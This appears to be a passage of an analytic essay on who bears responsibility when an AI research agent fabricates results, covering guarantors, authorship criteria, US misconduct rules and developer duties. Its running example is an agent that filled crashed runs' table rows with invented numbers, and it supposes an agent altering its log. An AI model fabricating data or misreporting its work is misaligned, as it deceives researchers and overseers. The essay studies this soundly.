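As part of the solution, Hosseini and colleagues want researchers to be trained to spot errors and biases and to validate AI results. But they also worry that agents will erode the skills this requires. Today's senior researchers learned the foundations of their work by hand. If agents take over the routine tasks, later researchers may be less able to check results, even as guidelines increasingly tell them to. The essay suggests that scientists might not fully automate some entry-level work, such as experiments on how proteins interact, so that trainees can learn from it. A lab may therefore have to leave some analysis to its students if it wants a competent guarantor in ten years.

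Someone who is "not fully responsible" may still be partly responsible. A senior scientist who accepts the role knowing that she cannot do it is at fault for accepting. A postdoc who learns on her first day that she is the lab's AI guarantor has a much better excuse. Champagne and Tonkens call arrangements that only look voluntary "voluntold", and their theory would not hold her to such an arrangement. But they allow that accepting a job with a clear code of conduct can count as consent, so it matters whether the lab told her about the role before she took the job.

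### When a guarantor has control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, help to explain when such a role is real. They argue that it is not enough to have a human "in the loop". Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but does not have meaningful control. They set out two conditions that meaningful control requires:

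- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends partly on what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photos. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The agent that wrote the fabricated table has a similar flaw. It can complete the table truthfully as long as every run finishes, but when a run crashes, it completes the table anyway, at the expense of the truth. A lab that had seen only successful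 runs would not have noticed the flaw.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the human operators as part of the system, so appointing a guarantor can improve the system even though it does not change how the agent behaves. If she looks for crashed runs and can hold back the paper, what the lab publishes depends on what happened in the runs. She would probably approve the paper either way if she read only the draft.

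Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that arises when a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with research agents. The agent builder may know the software sometimes fills in missing rows but assume labs will check, while the guarantor accepts responsibility for the paper but assumes the software reports every crash.

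Their example of an airline pilot suggests how to avoid this. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, that the aircraft's systems will allow the pilot to avoid a collision. The designers should not make that check unduly difficult. Similarly, a guarantor should find out whether the agent keeps a usable log before accepting the role, and should refuse if it doesn't.

Meaningful control does not guarantee good behaviour. If a lab wants papers whether or not they are true, and knowingly uses an agent that supplies them, the agent responds to the lab's reasons and the lab understands what it is doing. The lab is plainly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap.

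### The moral crumple zone

Making someone responsible for a system without giving them control over it can be worse than appointing no one. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technological system at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

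One of the main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But a valve had jammed open and was draining cooling water, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error, leaving out much of the reason the operators made mistakes.

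In aviation, a rule can produce the same effect. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to take over. The plane crashed, killing 228 people. Two of the three pilots had flown mostly in highly automated Airbuses. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally decreases with automation and that unused skills deteriorate. A guarantor who has approved 200 sound papers in a row may likewise read the next one less carefully.

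Unlike scapegoating, a moral crumple zone can result from how the system is organised, without anyone choosing a victim. This is a problem for the blank check. Champagne and Tonkens expect people who might face punishment to take more care, but a guarantor can do so only if she has the means. If she doesn't, her signature may even make the lab less careful, because its director knows that someone else will take the blame.

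A person in a moral crumple zone may still be partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Volvo operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off. According to Champagne and Tonkens, the safety driver was streaming a television show. The driver may well deserve some blame, but blaming only the driver would ignore Uber's decisions about the car.

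### Fifty drafts a week

Time is the resource a guarantor is most likely to lack. Suppose a lab's agent writes 50 drafts a week and each takes four hours to audit. Checking a log for crashed runs may take only an hour, but someone who vouches for the whole paper also has to trace the main numbers to their sources, confirm that the agent used the data it describes and look for unreported experiments. The audits would take 200 hours a week, which is full-time work for five people at 40 hours each.

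One full-time guarantor can audit ten drafts a week, but the agent writes 50. If she signs them all, she has 48 minutes for each, a fifth of the time she needs. If she signs only the drafts she has audited, the backlog grows by 40 a week. After ten weeks, 400 drafts are waiting, which would take her 40 weeks to audit even if the agent stopped writing. The lab would probably press her to sign faster long before the backlog grew that large.

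The audits also make each paper more expensive. Producing 50 drafts costs $750, or $15 each, while auditing them costs $10,000, or $200 each, if an auditor's time costs $50 an hour. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar imbalance across science, with agents making ideas abundant and relatively cheap while testing them remains slow and costly. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on the company's Co-Scientist agent, warns that one made-up claim on the tenth page can invalidate everything the agent has written. Finding that claim can require a scientist with deep expertise, so the lab cannot fill the five posts with whoever is free.

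The lab could hire the five auditors, but then the guarantor would be vouching for other people's audits. To keep the problem of many hands from recurring among the auditors, she would need authority over them and enough time to recheck some of their work.

The lab could also audit a random sample. Suppose again that each draft has a 10% chance of containing a fabricated result. A sample of ten would contain no fabrications about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so one clean week is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Several months of samples would give a good estimate of how often it fabricates results, but would not show which of the unaudited papers are sound. A guarantor who relies on sampling can honestly vouch only for the lab's procedure and the papers she audited.

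The simplest solution is to submit no more than ten papers a week. This gives up much of the agent's apparent gain, but most of that gain came from skipping the checks. Hosseini and colleagues note that finding and fixing an agent's errors may sometimes take more effort than using existing methods.

Time is one of four things that a guarantor would need:

| Need | What the lab has to provide | What happens without it |
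|---|---|---|
| Logs | Complete records that the agent cannot edit | She cannot tell that a run crashed |
| Time | No more drafts than she can audit | She signs papers she has not checked |
| Skill | Training in the field and in how agents fail | She opens the log but misses the problem |
| Power to stop submission | A rule that no paper goes out without her approval | She finds the false rows and the lab submits the paper anyway |

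The power to stop a submission may be the hardest to use, although it is the easiest to grant on paper. The safety leads that improved some teams of AI agents had permission to change any file, but a human guarantor also has to be willing to use her authority, which is difficult if the lab director decides whether to renew her contract. Hosseini and colleagues worry that handing more tasks to agents will weaken the competence and courage that researchers need to challenge results. The lab could help by having someone outside the project employ the guarantor and by recording every time the director overrules her.

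If the lab withholds one of the four and the guarantor has no real choice but to sign, whoever withheld it deserves most of the blame for what she misses. If she could have refused but signed anyway, she shares the blame.

A guarantor with all four would probably have caught the fabricated table. She would have opened the log, found the two crashes and sent the draft back. If she had not bothered to open the log, she would be to blame, but the agent builder would keep its share of the responsibility and the scientist would keep her duties as an author. If the agent had altered its log in a new way that her safeguards could not reasonably have prevented, the guarantor would owe the other group an explanation but would not deserve blame, even if she had agreed in advance to take responsibility for whatever the agent did.

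## What authorship and misconduct rules ask of the scientist

Few labs have a guarantor, but every paper has authors, who take on duties under the journal's rules when they sign it. A scientist who reports made-up results may also face a research misconduct inquiry. The authorship rules make it fairly clear who has to answer for the fabricated table, but it is much less clear that the scientist who submitted it committed misconduct.

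### What an author agrees to

The best-known definition of authorship comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and many journals outside medicine use something similar. An author has to meet all four of its criteria:

1. make a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. draft the paper or review it critically for important intellectual content;
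3. approve the final version; and
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The fourth criterion is close to what Kiener recommends, which is agreeing in advance to be answerable. An author who hears that rows four and five may be false must make sure the question is investigated, no matter who made the mistake. But the author has not agreed to accept blame for every error in the paper.

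A research agent might meet the ICMJE's first two authorship criteria, but the ICMJE excludes AI tools from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, gives much the same reason and adds that a tool has no legal standing, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. COPE also holds authors fully responsible for the parts of a manuscript that an AI tool produced.

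Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend the exclusion. They add that authors have to consent to publication, and that only a moral agent can give valid consent. They then set out three duties for the humans who sign:

- *Oversight.* Scientists should stay involved throughout a project and treat the agent as if it were a graduate student or postdoc who will make mistakes and need criticism.
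- *Disclosure.* The paper should name the system and its version and describe exactly what it did, such as whether it designed or ran the experiments.
- *Accountability.* After publication, the authors should answer questions, share data and code, correct the record and respond to any allegation of misconduct.

Disclosure alone would not have helped much with the fabricated table, because the two rows would still have been false even if the paper had said that an AI agent ran the experiments and drafted it. The failure was in oversight. Robert Pennock, writing in American Scientist (2024), compares signing a paper to endorsing a cheque. By signing, scientists affirm that they have checked the protocols, data, calculations and results and will stand by them. On that view, the scientist who read only the draft vouched for checks she had not made.

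### When nobody qualifies as an author

The four criteria can leave a paper with no eligible author. Suppose the scientist gives the agent a one-line task, reads the draft and suggests a few small changes. She is willing to take responsibility for the paper but has not contributed enough to be an author, while the agent that did the work cannot take responsibility for it. The AI-written manuscript that passed peer review at the ICLR workshop came close to this, although its human team had built the agent and selected its output.

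Some writers conclude that journals should name the agent as an author, or should stop requiring authors to be responsible. Resnik and colleagues reply that humans should contribute more from the beginning, so that somebody qualifies as an author. If the project is already finished, they suggest that a person might still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment, though they consider this less than ideal.

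This is a good reply if the extra work is an audit, which makes the paper more reliable as well as giving it an author. But if the scientist spends an afternoon adding another interpretation just to qualify as an author, she would be accountable for all aspects of experiments she had hardly looked at. Journals could instead let a named person, such as a guarantor, vouch for a paper without claiming credit for the discovery, but the ICMJE criteria do not provide for a paper that has a guarantor but no author.

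The scientist could face a misconduct inquiry even if no one qualified as an author. The US rule covers people who propose, perform or review research or report its results, whether or not they qualify as authors.

### What co-authors owe

Some of the scientist's co-authors may have worked on only one part of the paper. The best-known inquiry into such co-authors' responsibilities concerned Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs who published a series of startling results on electronic devices around 2000. Other groups could not reproduce the results, and physicists noticed identical noise in graphs of supposedly different experiments. Bell Labs appointed a committee chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, which reported in September 2002.

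The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Schön had reused data from one experiment in another and had presented curves plotted from mathematical functions as measurements. He had no laboratory notebooks to show the committee and had deleted most of his raw data files.

The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. It had more difficulty deciding whether they had met their responsibilities as authors, because it found no widely accepted standard. It tried to balance the trust that collaboration requires against every researcher's responsibility for the truth of the results. It concluded that the co-authors had mostly done what they should, but it felt unqualified to decide whether Bertram Batlogg, the senior physicist who led the research, should have insisted on exceptional checks for such extraordinary claims.

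Schön had made nearly all the measurements alone, much as the agent did. But his colleagues were trusting a trained physicist with a reputation to lose, and most of his raw data no longer existed. The co-authors in the agent's case were trusting software, and any of them could have asked to see the log. In their favour, the fabricated table showed a new training method working on five datasets, which does not call for the kind of suspicion that Schön's extraordinary results did.

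Beasley's committee had already found Schön guilty when it cleared his co-authors. If an inquiry clears everyone who signed the paper with the fabricated table, there may be no culprit left. Investigators might therefore feel pressure to be harsher than Beasley's committee was, but the lack of another culprit is not evidence against a co-author.

Expectations have become somewhat clearer since 2002. ORBIT's *Addressing Accountability and Transparency in Scientific Authorship* describes a March 2026 proposal in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by a working group of researchers and institutional representatives. Under it, all authors would remain accountable for their own contributions, and some would take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work. A co-author who had only designed the training method would answer for the design, and the supervising scientist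 would presumably answer for the table.

### Recording what the agent did

This division of responsibility works only if the paper records who did what. In 1996 Pennock proposed that papers list each person's contribution, as film credits do, partly because this would help assign blame. Many journals now use a version of this idea, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT).

In *Who is responsible when AI helps to write science?*, Braun (2026) proposes a framework called CRediT-AI. According to *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, a summary from Braun's institute, IHS, it is no longer enough to state that "AI was used"; authors should specify where AI shaped the human contributions, and human researchers should keep responsibility for the scientific claims.

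A contribution statement in this spirit for the paper with the fabricated table might look like this:

| Task | Scientist | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the method to test | Chose it | None |
| Running the experiments | None | Wrote and ran the code |
| Compiling the results table | None | Compiled it |
| Checking the results | Read the draft | None |
| Writing the paper | None | Wrote the draft |

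The fourth row is the useful one because a reviewer who saw it would know that nobody had compared the table with the log, and could ask for the comparison before recommending the paper. The scientist might also be embarrassed to submit such a statement and decide to open the log.

However, the statement's usefulness depends on how specific its entries are. "Checked by the scientist" could mean that the scientist spent a day reading the log or only glanced at the abstract. Keeping responsibility with "human researchers" also leaves open which of them are responsible, and for what. The table omits the agent builder and the lab.

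### When a false result is misconduct

In the United States, Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs misconduct in biomedical and behavioural research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Department of Health and Human Services revised the rule in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The revised rule has applied to all institutions since January 1, 2026, according to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2026), which oversees it. Suppose the rule covers the scientist's project.

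Part 93 defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification includes changing or omitting results so that the research record is inaccurate. Rows four and five are made up, and leaving out the two crashes may count as falsification. If the agent had instead copied real numbers from the wrong experiment, that would look more like falsification than fabrication.

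None of this yet shows that the scientist committed misconduct. According to the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a finding requires:

- conduct that falls far outside what researchers in the field accept;
- one of three states of mind, namely intent, knowledge or recklessness; and
- enough evidence to make the allegation more likely true than not.

The Office of Research Integrity's nonbinding *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains the three mental states. The examples in the last column apply them to the fabricated table.

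| State of mind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Acting with the aim of carrying out the act | She tells the agent to fill the empty rows with plausible numbers |
| Knowing | Acting with awareness of the act | She realises that the rows are invented and submits the paper |
| Reckless | Acting with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | She knows the agent may have invented results and does not care whether it did |

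Negligence is not on the list, so a scientist who never thought about the risk, but should have, has not committed misconduct under this rule. Part 93 therefore requires something like the awareness that Zimmerman thinks all blame requires. Regulators can set this standard without accepting Zimmerman's argument, because a finding of misconduct can end a career and it makes sense to reserve it for the worst cases. A negligent scientist may still deserve blame, and her university can discipline her, since Part 93 does not limit how institutions handle misconduct that falls outside its definition.

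The rule also excludes honest error. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) worry that people could label every mistake by an AI system an honest error, because the system has no intentions. But an inquiry into the table would concern the scientist's state of mind, and the agent's lack of intent is no evidence of whether she was honest.

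The university or the department has to prove misconduct. If the scientist pleads honest error, she has to prove it by the same standard. But the investigators must consider any credible evidence of honest error when deciding whether they have proved their own case. The log is likely to matter a great deal to both sides. If she deliberately destroys it after learning of the allegation, or says she has it and refuses to hand it over, that is evidence of misconduct.

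### How the rules apply to AI

A scientist cannot defend herself by arguing that the agent made up the data under a policy of the National Science Foundation, another large US funder, that NIH (2026) quotes. The policy covers fabrication that a person commits through other people or through tools, including AI tools. The argument also fails under Part 93, because it covers people who report made-up results and the scientist submitted the paper. NIH's list of possible misconduct also includes generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, and using AI tools, including agents, to write whole papers that may contain incorrect information.

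In August 2026 the Office of Research Integrity released guidance on generative AI, which applies the existing definitions of misconduct and creates no new offence. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* summarises what it means for researchers. Disclosing AI use can help in a defence against an allegation but is not a safe harbour. If a generative AI tool alters research data, the researcher has the burden of proving that this was an honest error.

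Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, an analysis by a consultancy, notes that the guidance does not specify which AI-generated materials researchers should keep. A lab might routinely delete its execution logs before anyone complains about a paper, and both sides would then find it hard to prove much. The guidance also leaves institutions to work out what counts as accepted practice. If nearly everyone in a field submits agents' papers without opening the logs, a scientist could argue that she did not depart from accepted practice. This defence seems weak, since no field accepts invented results, but it might help her in a dispute about how much checking she owed.

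European rules are stricter about concealment than Part 93. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2024) describes the 2023 revision of the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which requires researchers to report their use of AI and automated tools. The code also treats hiding the use of these tools in drafting a publication as a violation of research integrity. A scientist who concealed that an agent had written an accurate paper would therefore violate the code. Under Part 93, the concealment would matter mainly as evidence of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

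### Is it reckless to submit unchecked output?

Since the scientist did not know that the rows were false, recklessness is the only mental state that could apply to her. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) argues that using a generative AI tool without checking its output for fabrication is reckless. These tools are well known to invent facts and citations, so failing to check shows indifference to the risk.

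Their main example is a review of a drug's side effects. The review reports that 5 of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, but an AI tool invented all five articles. They argue that the citations are data here because the finding depends on them. The fabricated table is a simpler case, since a row of results is clearly data. Resnik and colleagues apply the same view of recklessness to research agents.

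ORI's guidance on state of mind, published two months after the article on citations, makes the argument harder to accept as a general rule. Investigators must show that the researcher knew of a risk under the particular circumstances and acted with indifference to it. Departing from accepted practice or failing to take enough care is not sufficient without that knowledge.

A scientist may not know about a risk even if it is well known. Suppose two scientists submit an agent's drafts without reading them. One has already found invented numbers in three of the agent's drafts and complained by email. The other is using an agent for the first time and believes the company's promise that every number comes from a log. Both are careless, but only the first clearly knows of the risk. By late 2026, plenty of published evidence showed that agents report false results, which makes ignorance less believable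 but does not prove what a particular person had read.

People can also fail to check for reasons other than indifference. A scientist might believe that a co-author had already compared the table with the log. If she had no good reason to believe this, she was negligent, but she still cared whether the table was accurate. Failing to check is strong evidence of recklessness in someone who knew of the risk, but it is not recklessness by definition.

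A rule that depends on what people know gives them only a limited incentive to avoid finding out, because someone who deliberately avoids reading about fabrication by agents probably suspects that it happens. Universities can reduce this incentive further by training everyone who uses an agent, since few could then claim not to have known. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, argues for setting standards in advance, partly because generative AI may lead to more unintentional fabrication.

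Resnik and Hosseini report that only a few findings of misconduct have rested on recklessness alone. Resnik and colleagues write that charging a scientist with an agent's fabrication would be unprecedented and would need clearer guidance on how reckless use differs from negligent use. ORI makes few misconduct findings overall. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) reports two with two weeks of the year left, compared with about ten in a typical year.

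### Must someone be to blame?

Resnik and colleagues go further than the misconduct rule. If an agent fabricates data, they would hold the human scientist morally responsible, and they think legal liability may follow in some cases. They admit that this may seem harsh, since people do not usually hold principal investigators fully responsible for what their students do. But they consider it morally indefensible to say that no one is responsible. Their argument is roughly as follows:

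1. When there is a serious problem with research, "someone must be held accountable".
2. The agent cannot be accountable, because it is not a moral agent.
3. So the humans who use the agent must take responsibility.

If "accountable" means answerable, this is reasonable. The group that lost three months needs somebody to explain what happened and correct the paper, and the scientist agreed to do both when she signed it. But the argument does not show that she is culpable. To show that, it would need to start from the premise that every serious false result is somebody's fault. Matthias denied this, so the argument cannot assume it. It also doesn't explain why the blame should go to the scientist and not to the agent builder, who is also human.

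Resnik and colleagues explain responsibility with the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The parent is responsible because the parent had a duty to supervise the child and, by failing to do so, helped cause the accident. But if the parent was holding the child's hand and the child grabbed the plate in an instant, the parent did not neglect any duty, though they should still apologise and probably pay for the plate. Resnik and colleagues describe backward-looking responsibility as deserving blame for *not performing* one's duty. By that definition, a scientist who supervised her agent properly is not to blame for what it fabricated.

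They could reply that proper supervision would nearly always catch a fabrication. This is true of the fabricated table, because the log shows both crashes. But then the scientist is to blame for not supervising the agent properly, and we don't need the premise that someone must be accountable to reach that conclusion.

Unlike a student, an agent has no career to lose, so checking that would be adequate for a student's results may be careless for an agent's. The scientist may therefore deserve more blame than a student's supervisor would, but only because she owed more care, not because there is no guilty student.

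A supervisor can be liable even when a student is guilty. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, a law firm's client alert, quotes a 2018 decision, *ORI v. Kreipke*, made under the earlier version of Part 93. According to that decision, a principal investigator or author can be liable for misconduct merely for recklessly allowing fabricated material to be included. If the same reasoning holds under the revised rule, a scientist who was reckless about her agent could be liable without any special principle for AI.

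### The fabricated table at three levels of checking

In the original case, the scientist read the draft but not the log. The table below compares this case with two variants, one in which she read nothing and one in which she audited the log but missed the crashes. In all three, we assume the paper went out with both false rows.

| What she checked | Her duties as an author | If she knew that agents sometimes invent results | If she did not know |
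|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Clearly failed | Very probably reckless | Negligent |
| The draft | Probably failed | Negligent or reckless | Negligent at most |
| The draft and the log | Met, if the audit was careful | Honest error, or negligence if the audit was careless | The same |

A scientist who approved a paper without reading any of it cannot have given it the critical review that the ICMJE requires. If she knew that agents invent results, approving it unread seems a clear case of indifference to that risk. If she did not know, she was seriously negligent but probably did not commit misconduct under Part 93. The journal could still retract the paper, and her university could discipline her.

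The original case is harder to judge. She read the draft, which shows some concern for its accuracy. If she thought a careful reader would spot invented numbers, she was mistaken and probably negligent. But if she knew that invented rows look just like real ones, that runs often crash, and that the log would take an hour to read, then reading the draft was little more than a formality, and investigators could reasonably call her reckless. An email in which she wrote "two runs may have failed, but the table looks fine" would make their case much stronger.

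Auditing the log does not always help her. If she found the crashes, realised that the rows were invented and submitted the paper anyway, she acted knowingly, which is worse than reading nothing. If she looked carefully and missed two error messages among thousands of lines, she made an honest error. If the agent had altered the log so that both runs appeared to have finished, her defence would be stronger still. She would have to prove any such defence, so she should keep notes on what she checked and a copy of the log as she found it.

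She has to correct the paper once she learns that the rows are false, however much she checked beforehand. If she still cites the five-dataset result in a grant application the following year, she is knowingly reporting a fabricated result, even if the original mistake was honest.

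## What developers and laboratories answer for

Misconduct rules apply to the people who carry out or report research. Neither the company that trained the model nor the company that built the agent saw the paper with the fabricated table, and the lab's managers may not have either. But all of them contributed to the false rows, and the group that lost three months may reasonably ask what each owes.

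### Control, knowledge, capacity and duty

King thinks it is too simple to say that the scientist who presses the final button is responsible for everything an AI system does. Many others contribute, including data providers, cloud laboratories, funders and publishers, and they know and control different things. A model provider may know of a limitation that users cannot see, for example, and a user may ignore a clear warning. King therefore proposes that responsibility should follow four things:

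1. control over the relevant action;
2. knowledge of the risk, or the fact that it was reasonably foreseeable;
3. capacity to prevent or reduce the harm; and
4. the formal duties assigned to each party.

The table below applies these criteria to the fabricated table.

| | Control | Knowledge | Capacity to prevent | Formal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Shaped the model's behaviour in general | Knew that models fabricate, but not about this experiment | Could train and test against fabrication, with uncertain success | Little beyond its contracts and any AI law that applies |
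| Agent builder | Decided what the software does after a crash | Could have found the problem by testing a failed run | Could stop the software filling cells that have no saved measurement | Mostly what its contract or licence says |
| Deploying lab | Chose the agent and set the rules for its use | Could have read the published evidence | Could require a check of the log before submission | Duties as an employer and under funders' rules |
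| Supervising scientist | Set the task and submitted the paper | Had the log of this run | Could have found the crashes in about an hour | Strong, as an author |

The criteria point to different people. Formal duty points clearly to the scientist. Control points to both her and the agent builder, since she decided to submit the paper and the builder decided what happens when a run fails.

The scientist was best placed to find out about these two crashes, but the companies probably knew more about the general tendency. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), all at the model developer Google DeepMind, acknowledge that frontier models are prone to fabricating experimental results. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) lists misrepresentation and hallucination among the drawbacks of the research agent it introduces. A company that publishes such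 a statement cannot claim it was unaware of the risk, but it has warned its users, which Matthias's elevator company might not have done. How much the warning helps the company depends on whether users can act on it. "The agent may hallucinate" is much less useful to a scientist than "check the log for crashed runs before you use a results table".

King warns of an "industrialisation of error", in which one defective model or workflow repeats the same hidden mistake in thousands of outputs. The agent's builder is in a much better position to prevent this than any one lab. If a thousand labs each publish 100 papers by the same agent, reading every log takes 100,000 hours at an hour per paper. If the builder could spend 500 hours changing the software so that it no longer fills empty cells, the work would come to 18 seconds per paper. The logs would still be needed, because an agent could still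 copy a real number from the wrong experiment.

King does not say how to weigh the criteria when they conflict, but they may not need a single ranking because they help with different questions. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to AI, assigns duties of prevention partly according to who can control the system or its surroundings. It treats this ability as a reason to consider giving someone a duty, but not as proof that they already had a legal duty or deserve blame. So the agent builder's ability to change the software is a good reason to ask it to do so now. Whether the builder was to blame for the false rows depends more on what it knew when it released the software and how much testing it did.

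### The responsibility map

King also proposes that every autonomous research system should have a responsibility map. Before using the system, an institution would decide who may approve each kind of experiment, who oversees the work and who can stop it. It would also decide who checks the findings, investigates failures and reports incidents, and who is legally and ethically accountable for the system. The map has to be clearer when the system is more autonomous and its actions are harder to reverse.

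The lab that produced the fabricated table could have answered some of these questions easily. The scientist authorised the experiment and could have stopped it. But nobody was monitoring the runs, and apparently nobody had the job of checking the table against the log. Probably nobody had the job of telling the agent's builder about a fabrication either, so the same thing could happen at another lab. Drawing up the map would have exposed these omissions before the agent wrote anything.

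However, the lab can assign tasks only to its own staff. It cannot require the agent builder to investigate a failure unless their contract says so, and a small lab has little power to negotiate such a term. The lab may also fill the map with names without changing anything else. King warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process creates an illusion of accountability. A guarantor without the means to do the job would have the same effect.

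### Should the creator answer first?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect that whoever created an AI scientist will, at least initially, hold both the responsibility and the credit for its results. They make this forecast in an appendix they describe as speculative, and do not argue for it as a rule. Linking responsibility to credit has some appeal, though, because a company that advertises its agent's discoveries as its own achievement is in a poor position to blame the agent's fabrications entirely on the customer.

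Expert opinion also gives some support for starting with developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about who is responsible for addressing a range of AI risks. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and at most moderate responsibility to users. One expert reasoned that developers choose a model's design and default settings. The experts were judging who should reduce risks, though, not who is to blame for harm that has already happened. AI users in general also have much less influence than a scientist who has the execution log and decides whether to submit the paper.

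A rule that the creator answers first has practical problems too. The fabricated table has at least two creators, because one company trained the model and another built the agent. The lab might also have changed the agent, for example by switching to a cheaper model or turning off a check. Neither company can correct the paper, since neither is an author.

### Should the user answer for everything?

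Many research institutions assign responsibility first to the researchers who use AI. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), which concerns German research on the universe and matter, reports wide agreement among scientists that "Machines cannot relieve humans of their responsibility," and that researchers remain accountable for the outcomes of AI systems and must keep the ability to verify them. The University of Utah's *VPR statement on the use of AI in research* tells users to accept responsibility for what generative AI produces. It warns that these tools have been found to fabricate material, and that authors who rely on such material without checking it could face a misconduct finding.

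This has the advantage of being simple. Readers know whom to ask, and whoever decides whether to submit has a reason to check.

However, the principle that humans remain responsible leaves open which humans, and they could include the people who designed the agent. Researchers are required to be able to verify results, but this depends partly on the agent's builder, because they cannot check a run if the software keeps no usable log. A university that warns its researchers about fabrication knows the risk, so it still shares responsibility if it rewards them for submitting more papers than they can check.

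*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) summarises a more general argument for holding users responsible, from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. If hospital staff use a program to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources, they are as responsible for the result as they would be if they had thrown darts at a weighted dartboard. That seems right, but the staff had already decided how to allocate the resources, and the program only supplied the random numbers. The scientist did not decide that the agent should fill in missing rows. She is responsible for delegating the work and for what she failed to check, but using the software does not make the builder's decision about crashed runs hers.

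### Dividing the work

Lang and colleagues propose sharing responsibility instead. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his own is highly confident that it is benign. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies. Nobody can explain why the system was wrong. Lang and colleagues think such systems create four gaps, which they would divide as follows:

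| Task | Who should take it on in medicine | The equivalent for the fabricated table |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating errors | Programmers and their companies | The agent builder and model developer test what happens after a crash |
| Explaining results | The hospital and its staff | The lab and the scientist explain how they got the table |
| Accounting for harm afterwards | The hospital and its staff | The lab and the scientist answer to the other group and try to make amends |
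| Preventing a repeat | Programmers and their companies | The agent builder and model developer fix the agent |

In their view, people can take on these tasks without being to blame. The companies chose to build a system that no one fully understands, the hospital chose to use it, and all of them knew it would sometimes be wrong. The companies and the hospital should therefore volunteer to share the consequences, so that no individual bears them alone. Lang and colleagues leave open whether this would work outside medicine, but suggest that it may suit other settings with a clear organisational structure.

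Volunteering for a duty does not make anyone more able to fulfil it. Lang and colleagues think the gaps exist because the system's opacity may make these duties impossible to fulfil. Programmers who cannot find out why the system missed a tumour still cannot do so after accepting responsibility for preventing a repeat. This is less of a problem for the fabricated table, because the agent builder can block cells that have no saved measurement without understanding why the model invents numbers.

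A more serious difficulty arises if the agent builder refuses. Lang and colleagues hold that refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy, since the task goes beyond what anyone can demand. A lab would then have very little to complain about when its supplier ignores a report of fabrication. Usually, though, the builder already has a duty to act. Once it knows that its software invents rows and can fix the problem cheaply, continuing to sell the software unchanged looks like ordinary negligence or worse.

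This division of tasks is still sensible because the scientist can explain and correct the paper, and the agent builder can change the software for every lab. The other group should be able to go to the scientist first, but it should not have to accept "the agent did it" as an excuse from her or "the user should have checked" from the builder.

### What the terms say

Companies' terms of use usually leave most of the checking to the user. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users required them to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate, and prohibited them from presenting output as human work. Sakana AI's licence for The AI Scientist requires anyone who uses the code to disclose the use of AI prominently in the resulting manuscript.

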